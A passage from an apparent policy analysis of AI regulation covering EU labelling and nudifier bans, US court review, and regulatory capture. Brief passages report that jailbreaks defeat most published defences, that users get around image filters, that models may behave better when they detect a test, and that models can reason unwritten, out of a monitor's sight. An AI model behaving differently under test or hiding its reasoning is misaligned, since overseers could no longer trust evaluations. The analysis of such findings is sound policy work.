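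Compliance was poor while labelling was mostly voluntary. Early in 2025 Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% visibly labelled deepfakes. Later that year the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on major social platforms. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them, though many had promised to label such content. These figures are a useful baseline for judging the new laws, but they don't measure the laws' effects.

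In February 2026 China's internet regulator reported action against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These figures show that officials are enforcing the rule, but not how many people comply with it, which would require an estimate of how much unlabelled content remained.

Labels may not achieve what legislators hope, even when everyone sees them. Gallegos and colleagues tested AI-written policy arguments on 1,601 Americans in 2025. The arguments moved readers' views by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Most participants believed the labels about who wrote the text, but the labels did not significantly change how much it persuaded them. A label can still help someone recognise a fake photograph, where the question is whether an event happened, but it is less useful against an argument that is persuasive whoever wrote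 it.

### The ban on nudification apps

A nudification app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic naked one. People had downloaded deepfake pornography apps more than 705 million times by 2026, according to Euronews (2026). The scandal that moved European legislators involved a general chatbot, Elon Musk's Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexual images of people and 20,000 of children in less than two weeks around the start of 2026, according to Eunews.

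The European Parliament announced in mid-January that it would seek a ban, and the ban began to apply on 2 December, less than eleven months later. By comparison, the Commission proposed the high-risk rules in April 2021, and the first of them will apply more than six and a half years later.

The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell or provide a system made for either purpose. It also may not provide a general system if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Users break the ban only if they produce the material deliberately.

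This ban was easier to write than a rule on a model's internal safety, for several reasons. Anyone can recognise the forbidden result, and a victim can report it. Authorised testers can give the system a photograph and a request and see what it produces, without understanding how the model works. Hardly anyone defends the product, so the legislature had little lost benefit to consider. The known exceptions, such as medical imaging, are few enough to list.

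Even so, the amendment needs a very long passage to define the limits of its ban. It excludes cartoons, images of people who cannot be identified, and realistic pictures in which intimate parts are covered. The last exclusion matters because many of Grok's images showed people in bikinis or underwear, and the ban would not apply to those.

The rule for general systems also uses broad language, like the high-risk rules. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The amendment suggests methods such as removing sexual images from training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output, but requires none of them. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Google already block requests for such images but that users can get around the blocks. Officials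 will therefore have to decide how often users can evade a safeguard before it counts as inadequate.

Open-weight image models are the hardest case. According to Köver, someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the modified version. The original developer is liable only if the model can produce the material without "significant technical modification". In 2025 Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of particular people, almost all of them women. A user can create such a variant from about 20 photographs in 15 minutes on a home computer. If regulators consider this a significant modification, developers of open models will face little risk of liability under the ban. If they don't, the ban could make some open image models very difficult to release lawfully in the EU.

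*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover and that national authorities are the main enforcers. The German regulator has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work under the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so it would probably handle a new case against Grok. National authorities oversee many of the small, anonymous websites, whose owners may be impossible to trace or fine.

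Guidance for the EU's ban on AI nudifiers was also late. In June 2026, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the practical arrangements for enforcement were "not yet fully defined" (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*). The Commission's consultation on draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban began, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). It is too early to know whether the ban has reduced the number of sexual images made without consent.

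### Requiring safety without a proven remedy

None of these requirements specifies how to make a general-purpose model reliably safe, because nobody knows how. Developers have many partial remedies, but skilled attackers defeat most of them. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar tricks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

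A legislature that simply requires models to be safe may set a requirement that no company can meet. Companies would then have to withhold their models or, more likely, officials would come to accept less than the law requires.

A rule that names a method can become outdated, either because better methods appear or because the required one becomes less useful. Early in 2025 Anthropic reported that a new set of filters had cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts in its tests from 86% to 4.4%. A 2024 law requiring the best methods then in use could have left companies spending money on weaker ones. In 2025 a legislature might sensibly have required developers to monitor a model's written reasoning, but AISI's December 2026 results show that models can now do much more reasoning without writing it down.

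Supporters of performance standards reply that such standards avoid both mistakes. For example, a rule could limit how often a model gives dangerous help, while leaving developers free to replace their filters whenever they found better ones. This reply is good for harms that testers can produce and recognise, such as nudified images, but much weaker for rare and severe failures, which require many tests.

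Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and testers run *n* independent tests. The chance that they see no failure at all is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If an AI system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. Testers who see no failures can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, a thousand tests without a failure rule out a rate above 0.3%, and ruling out a rate above 1 in a million takes about 3 million. OpenAI said in mid-2025 that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that volume, 1 failure in a million would mean 2,500 failures a day.

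The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. This is often untrue for AI, for reasons that don't apply to a car's stopping distance. Attackers search for prompts that work rather than choosing them at random, and may then share them with thousands of others. A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it does in real use. As Brookings acknowledges in its defence of SB 1047, it is difficult to bring out everything a frontier model can do, so testers may not know which failures to count.

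Legislators can require reasonable care or the state of the art instead of setting a numerical threshold. Under SB 1047, a court would have considered whether a developer's safety protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparable models. Such a standard rises as the industry improves, so it does not tie developers to old methods. But because it compares developers only with one another, a company can meet it with an unsafe model when even the best available safeguards are unreliable.

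## How courts limit each approach

When a company challenges a design rule in court, a US agency has to defend its evidence, reasoning and reading of the statute. Judges expect this because a design rule binds a whole industry and can cost it billions of dollars. An agency that only demands information has much less to prove, because judges see the demand as a way to find out facts, and it leaves the company's products unchanged. They also accept that an agency often can't show why it needs a document before reading it.

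### Demands for information

The basic test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). An appeals court had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices. About four years after the producers reported that they had complied, the FTC demanded detailed new reports from them. It had no evidence that any of them had broken the order, and two companies refused.

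The Court sided with the FTC, holding that a demand is valid if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. It said that even "official curiosity" could justify a demand, and compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law.

The Court did set some limits. The FTC could not, for example, make a car company file cars with its reports. But a company that considers a demand excessive must first ask the agency to narrow it, which neither salt producer had done. The Court left open what a company could do if the government let daily fines build up while avoiding a hearing.

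The FTC relied heavily on this power in August 1975, when it ordered 450 of the largest American manufacturers to report their revenue, costs, profits and assets for each line of business. It wanted to find industries with unusually high profits and then choose targets for antitrust investigations. The FTC rejected objections from 180 of the companies, and the dispute went to court.

In *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the companies on all the main points. The court held that an order to file a report is an investigative act, so the FTC didn't have to go through public rulemaking first. For the same reason, the court didn't have to decide whether the orders were "arbitrary and capricious", the standard it would apply to a rule. A company that objected to the cost had to show that compliance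 threatened to disrupt its normal business. The trial judge had found that even the highest cost estimates were trivial compared with the companies' operating budgets.

Some of the companies were already defending FTC cases and feared that the agency's lawyers would use the new data against them. The D.C. Circuit told them to raise that objection in those cases, because it concerned how the FTC used the data and did not limit the agency's right to collect it. A court would probably respond similarly to an AI developer that fears its incident reports will help a prosecutor.

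The FTC's win in court didn't make the survey quick or useful. The FTC had started work on the form in 1970, and the litigation continued for about three years after the 1975 orders. When GAO, the audit office of Congress, approved the form for the fourth time, it urged the FTC to start weighing the programme's benefits against its costs.

### When a demand is retaliation

An agency may not demand information to punish a company for its speech. In 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported that advertisements on Elon Musk's platform X had appeared beside antisemitic posts. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a 16-page civil investigative demand for financial records, details of its editorial methods and communications with other groups. Media Matters sued, and in August a district judge blocked the demand.

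In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit refused to lift that block during the appeal. To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that the First Amendment protects its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. The FTC disputed only the last point. The court cited hostile remarks by people the FTC's chairman had hired, his promises to investigate advertising boycotts, and the agency's failure to state which violation it suspected.

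A company normally cannot challenge an FTC demand until the agency sues to enforce it. The D.C. Circuit made an exception for Media Matters because the organization was already losing contacts and cutting back its reporting. However, the court stressed that the facts were unusual and the ruling was preliminary.

The case ended without a final decision on retaliation. The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, a few days after the appeal hearing, and said its settlements with advertising companies had resolved the matter. Media Matters replied that the agency seemed to be avoiding an adverse ruling, according to MediaPost's *FTC Wants To Withdraw Appeal Against Media Matters*. The court dismissed the appeal on 4 May. Bensur (2026) explains in *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit "Media Matters For America"* that the FTC also promised not to issue a comparable demand.

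Three days later another judge blocked a demand to the Endocrine Society, a medical association that had published guidelines on gender-affirming care. The FTC withdrew the demand in June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Endocrine Society v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Courts may not extend these rulings far. In a similar case that May, a judge wondered whether it would set a bad precedent to call a demand retaliatory just because officials had criticised the treatment in a policy statement (Law360's *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026)).

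The Supreme Court has also made it easier to challenge subpoenas early. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, decided in April 2026, it held unanimously that a state's subpoena for donor information could cause a First Amendment injury before any court had enforced it. But the ruling concerned access to federal court and did not decide whether the subpoena was valid, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* points out.

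These cases could help an AI developer that believes an agency is punishing its views on regulation, a risk Anthropic has described to investors. The developer would need evidence that its views caused the demand. That would be hard to show if its models had recently broken into other organisations' systems, because the agency would have an obvious alternative reason to investigate.

### Reports to officials and public statements

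The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are fairly lenient when a law makes a seller disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about its product. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, such a requirement generally survives if it is reasonably related to a legitimate government interest and isn't unduly burdensome. If a law makes a company express an opinion on a contested subject, courts may apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

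A confidential report to an agency usually raises fewer legal problems than a public statement. The company doesn't have to tell its customers anything, and judges have long accepted mandatory tax returns, accident reports and similar filings. But two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show that the content of a report can matter more than who reads it.

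*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year to the state attorney general, who had to publish the reports, on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it would force companies to reveal their opinions on controversial subjects. California settled in February 2025, agreeing not to enforce the disputed parts and paying about $345,000 in legal fees. Companies still have to publish their terms of service.

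*NetChoice v. Bonta* went further because the reports in that case were confidential. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required companies to assess whether their online services could expose children to harmful content, plan how to reduce the risk, and give the assessment to the attorney general on request. California argued that the public would never see the assessments, but the Ninth Circuit replied in August 2024 that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government receives the speech, and it left the requirement blocked. In March 2025 a district judge blocked the whole Act, and California appealed.

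AI incident reports are probably safer than either of these requirements, since a developer can state when a model broke into a system and what it did there without taking a political position. Safety frameworks are less certain. California's SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it judges catastrophic risk, which experts dispute, but the risk comes from the developer's own product and not from what other people post. That difference gives the state a better argument than it had in *X Corp.*

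The case most directly relevant to AI developers is still open. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI, covering twelve listed topics. xAI sued to challenge the law at the end of December 2025, just before it took effect. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) notes that the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, so compelled speech is only part of its case.

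In March 2026 a district judge refused to block AB 2013, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). On 18 November xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse that decision. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), so the law remains enforceable against xAI for now.

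California argues that the law serves an important public interest in transparency. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supports the state. In the institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, a legal fellow argues that AI companies shouldn't be the ones to decide what the public learns about their systems. The institute's support is notable because free-speech groups often oppose government demands on speakers, as several did in the Media Matters case.

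### Trade secrets

xAI also argues that AB 2013 destroys trade secrets. Its complaint describes training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and a trade secret can count as property.

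The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that publishing test data pesticide makers had given the EPA could be a taking if the government had promised to keep the data secret. A company that submitted data knowing the law allowed publication had no such claim. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredients, in order of quantity, for possible publication.

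Competitors could learn much more from a cigarette maker's ranked list of ingredients than from an AI developer's general description of its training data. xAI's claim therefore looks weaker than Philip Morris's, unless xAI can show that even a short summary would reveal something valuable. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) says Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. CAIDP supports the law, but if its account is right, those two developers evidently think they can publish a summary without revealing their secrets.

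Trade secrets seldom excuse a company from giving information to an agency in confidence. In the line-of-business case, the D.C. Circuit held that confidentiality concerns did not justify withholding data from the FTC, and that it was too early to argue about publication. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority can face criminal charges. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from their public documents, but they must describe the kind of information removed, give a reason and keep the full text for five years.

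### Rules about how products work

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) set out how US courts check an agency's reasons for a rule. A rule is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to reflect expert judgement.

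The case arose after NHTSA revoked its requirement for automatic restraints in 1981. The agency had concluded that most carmakers would install automatic belts that owners could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court unanimously found this reasoning inadequate because NHTSA had not considered requiring airbags instead. The Court also held that an agency must justify revoking a rule as carefully as adopting one. Close review can therefore protect a safety rule from a new administration that dislikes it.

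In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), an earlier challenge to automatic restraints, a federal appeals court accepted that NHTSA could require technology carmakers had not yet perfected. But it found that the agency had specified its crash-test dummy too loosely. Features such as the flexibility of the neck could vary so much that two dummies could both meet the specification and give different results for the same car. The court therefore held that the standard did not meet the statute's requirement that it be objective, and delayed it until NHTSA specified the dummy more precisely.

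An agency writing an AI standard under a similar statute would have an even harder time, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. The agency could set a maximum failure rate over many trials, but it would have to specify the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts precisely enough for two laboratories to agree on the result. Publishing those details would also help developers train their models to pass.

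Agencies lost another advantage in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The case arose from a monitoring rule that required herring boats to pay for the observers who recorded their catch.

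In January 2025 a federal appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to strike down net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. An agency that based AI design rules on an old, general statute would run a similar risk. NHTSA faces less of this risk when it regulates cars, because Congress expressly told it to set practicable safety standards, and judges still respect discretion that a statute clearly grants.

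This difference in review encourages agencies to gather information rather than set design rules. An FTC study needs a vote and a list of questions, while a design rule needs years of evidence that may still not satisfy a judge. Mashaw and Harfst partly attribute NHTSA's retreat from rules to this difficulty. Legislatures can avoid some of it by writing design requirements into statute. A court can't strike down a statute for poor reasoning as it can an agency's rule, but it can still find the statute unconstitutional.

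### Whether a model's output is speech

Developers can argue that a rule about what a model may write or draw regulates speech, either their own or their users'. The argument is strongest when the rule depends on content. In 2024 a judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election material after the maker of a Kamala Harris parody video sued. The law allowed labelled parody, but the required label would have filled the video's whole screen. The judge struck the law down in August 2025.

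Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output receives the same protection. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against Character Technologies over her son's suicide to proceed. The judge said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question. Even if the output is not the developer's speech, users may have a right to receive it.

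Rules about a model's function are easier to defend. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the code did. A shutdown requirement has nothing to do with the ideas a model expresses, so a court would probably apply a similarly lenient test. A rule against helping users build weapons would be harder to classify, because it concerns both a dangerous capability and the content of an answer.

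### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law could displace, or preempt, state AI rules even if they satisfy the First Amendment. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for the first major proposal to do this, a ten-year freeze on enforcing many state AI laws. The freeze treated disclosure and design rules alike, including laws that imposed "design, performance, data-handling, documentation" or similar requirements specifically on AI. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

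President Trump's executive order of December 2025 treats disclosure requirements and design mandates somewhat differently. It told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. It also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs". A federal reporting duty might therefore replace state ones, but the order proposed no federal replacement for the design rules it targeted. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court.

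The order's plan for federal legislation would not override state child-safety laws, so California's chatbot reminder requirement would probably remain in force. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development. Depending on its wording, such legislation could override reporting laws such as SB 53 and any future shutdown requirement.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Congress had not passed a general override by early December 2026. State reporting laws such as SB 53 therefore remain in force. If the FCC or FTC claimed that an existing statute overrides such laws, a court would not have to defer to the agency's reading under *Loper Bright*.

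### Review in the EU and the UK

European courts have no close equivalent of the American compelled-speech cases and mostly ask whether a demand or rule is lawful and proportionate. They can be stricter than American courts about why officials want information. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Commission demand to a cement company because the Commission had described the suspected offence too vaguely. The AI Act likewise requires the Commission to state the legal basis and purpose of a request to a model developer. EU judges are more lenient about design rules in legislation and usually overturn a policy choice only if it is manifestly inappropriate or breaches fundamental rights. UK courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can quash regulations and agency decisions that are unlawful, irrational or procedurally unfair. The Competition Appeal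 Tribunal applies the same principles to remedies the CMA imposes after a market investigation, so a company can't win just by showing that a different remedy would have been better.

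## How each approach can be captured

A decision that would survive any court challenge can still favour the company it was meant to restrain. In the best-known explanation, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that companies pay to lobby for favourable rules because each company gains a lot from them, while each member of the public loses too little to fight them. He concluded that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry", and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes this line in its discussion of AI. In one of his tests, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be lower where railways carried goods over short distances and so faced the greatest threat from trucks.

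*Law Proofing the Future* argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI fits that description well. But capture is hard to prove. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has pointed out that a rule can suit an industry that has captured no one, because companies sometimes want what the public wants.

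### Steering an inquiry

Officials who test models under voluntary agreements need the developer to invite them back, which gives them a reason to soften a critical report. Nobody has shown that AISI or CAISI has done so, but outsiders can't rule it out because they don't see the drafts.

Companies can also control what they hand over, as Cruise did when it left the dragging out of its crash report and Takata did when it sent millions of unexplained pages. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how companies can influence rules through excessive disclosure, which she called "information capture". A company floods an agency with technical detail, and the agency has to consider every significant comment or risk losing in court. Consumer groups with few engineers drop out, and officials settle the details mainly with the industry. Wagner and two colleagues later examined 90 EPA rules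 on toxic air pollution and found that, before the agency published its proposals, companies and their trade groups had more than a hundred times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did.

Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it can also hide a regulator's timidity. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors didn't know, because the Fed keeps such warnings secret. The Fed's own review, published after the collapse, found that supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix the problems. An office that receives AI incident reports in confidence could also fail to push developers hard enough, without the public knowing.

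Officials may also go easy on a company that might hire them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic after leaving the government in 2025, and the British institute has recruited senior researchers from the leading developers. There is no evidence that these moves affected a test. Research in other fields is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that government lawyers who left to defend companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission had mostly been tougher than their colleagues, perhaps to show future employers their skill.

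### Evidence from AI policy

Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts for a 2024 study of capture in American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned the capture of academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. Seven mentioned the status company experts enjoy among officials, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize certain goals.

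These numbers show which channels the experts thought important, not how often companies succeeded. The interviews also predate SB 53, the federal testing order and the FTC's 2026 investigation, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for information capture in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than anyone else's.

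A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, so companies may leave the formal argument to the groups that represent them.

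About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but other groups cited their own work at similar rates. Just 38 organisations, including civil society groups and universities, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Among businesses' self-citations, 64% were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. That is a fair reading, but their method could have missed some capture. They excluded reports attached to comments, which is where much of a flood of information would be. They also counted citations rather than measuring influence, and earlier studies they review found that well-resourced businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Studying comments also misses what companies say in private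 meetings. Wagner's figures on informal contacts and the experts' emphasis on agenda-setting both suggest that companies have most of their influence before the public is invited to comment.

### Rules that burden rivals

Stigler's theory applies most directly to design mandates, because large and small companies often pay about the same to develop a required feature. For example, a $5 million safety feature would cost 0.05% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $50 million. The large company may therefore gain from a strict rule, even though it has to pay to comply.

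American toy makers went through something like this. Mattel recalled many toys in 2007 because of lead paint, and in 2008 Congress required independent laboratories to test children's products. The law let a company use its own laboratory if it protected the staff from internal pressure, and in 2009 officials approved several of Mattel's. Small toy makers, which had no laboratories, had to pay outsiders until Congress eased the rules for them in 2011. Mattel's laboratories may well have been competent, but Mattel, whose recalls helped prompt the law, could comply more cheaply than many companies that had done nothing wrong.

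AI developers have so far mostly not sought strict rules to hold back competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would have applied mainly to companies of their size. The revenue threshold in SB 53 also spares small developers most of the cost. In American AI policy, companies weakening the rules looks like a larger risk than companies using strict rules against competitors. The experts Wei interviewed also worried most about weakened rules.

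Other industries can capture a design rule too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, including lawyers, universities, health care providers and media companies. In August 2025, for example, Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy, with the support of a social workers' association. The law may protect both vulnerable patients and therapists' incomes, so the association's support doesn't settle whether the law is a good one.

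### Who writes Europe's AI standards

JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee drafting the EU's standards for high-risk AI, does not publish its members' employers, and its code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, therefore used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify 143 people who claimed to be involved.

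Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and only 13, or 9%, from civil society. Most companies had a single representative, but Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee.

A multinational can get several seats because national standards bodies choose the delegates. It can join the body in each country where it has an office and ask to be on each delegation. It can also hire consultants, who don't have to name their clients publicly. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory of people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the starting point.

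The European Commission gave a different account in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It had no official figures but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Two months before that questionnaire, the Commission had told the campaigners that industry was still the majority.

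The two counts are hard to reconcile. The campaigners found only people who advertise their role, and they grouped consultants with corporations. Some consultants may have described themselves as independents. Neither count measures influence, which depends on who has time to attend meetings and write drafts. The Commission accepts that consumer groups, unions and similar bodies still struggle with the cost and length of the process, despite EU grants. But a small-business group chairs the working group on risk management.

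The Commission also acts as a check on the committee. In February 2025, about a dozen officials and researchers reviewed all the draft standards and found problems, including with the requirements' level of detail. The Commission refused to let an existing international standard satisfy the AI Act's duty to have a quality management system, because that standard uses a different concept of risk. JTC 21's chairman had said that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones, so the refusal went against their wishes.

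The Commission can only refuse to endorse a finished standard, not rewrite its technical content, and refusing one that is already late would cause further delay. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), which closed the case on 25 November, found no maladministration. This clears the Commission's conduct but does not make the experts' employers public.

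### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design before it can carry passengers, a stricter requirement than any AI developer faces. The FAA still approved the Boeing 737 MAX with a flaw that killed 346 people.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. To counter this, it added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.

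The FAA lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it has never had enough specialists to check everything. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in this programme. The FAA delegated roughly a third of the MAX's certification plans at first and nearly nine-tenths by late 2016.

The employees represented the FAA but depended on Boeing for pay and promotion. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of them said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. The House transportation committee published these figures in its 2020 report on the crashes.

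Boeing also gave the FAA incomplete information. It first told the agency that MCAS could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at low speed, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. That March, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present the aircraft as little different from older 737s, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA made MAX pilots train in a simulator.

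FAA rules did not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, but how strictly they applied depended on Boeing's estimate of the danger. Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would react correctly in about four seconds, so the rules didn't require a second sensor. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic, but the company did not tell the FAA.

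After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later, after most other countries had acted.

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA. A jury acquitted the technical pilot of fraud the following year. By then Congress had required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and given the agency a say in which of their employees may act on its behalf.

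Defenders of delegation can point out that US airlines went nine years under the same system, from 2009 to 2018, without a passenger dying in an accident, and that the people who design an aircraft often understand it best. Capture also wasn't the only cause of the 737 MAX crashes, since officials can't weigh facts that a company hides from them. But the House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour in other disputes. An AI regulator that let developers classify their own models' risks would depend on them in much the same way, and would have far less experience than the FAA of what usually goes wrong.

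### CAISSI and the White House

Politicians, like companies, can capture a regulator. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials from the Commerce Department to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

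*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article of 8 November carried by ABC News, describes some disorder at CAISSI. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. A director appointed in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

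Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute test results to please the technology industry. In that case, political capture would also be industry capture. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument has some merit, because officials can ignore a small, leaderless office in the Commerce Department, and CAISI needs influence for its findings to delay a dangerous release. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which could mean that it wants competent testing, a friendlier examiner or both.

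Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but without published results outsiders could not tell if it had. The halt in publication therefore matters more than the new reporting line. Political pressure on a design rule is easier to see than pressure on a testing centre. An aide can ask a centre to hold back a report without leaving any public record. When NHTSA proposed to delay the automatic braking rule, it had to publish its reasons and invite comments, and opponents can challenge the result in court.

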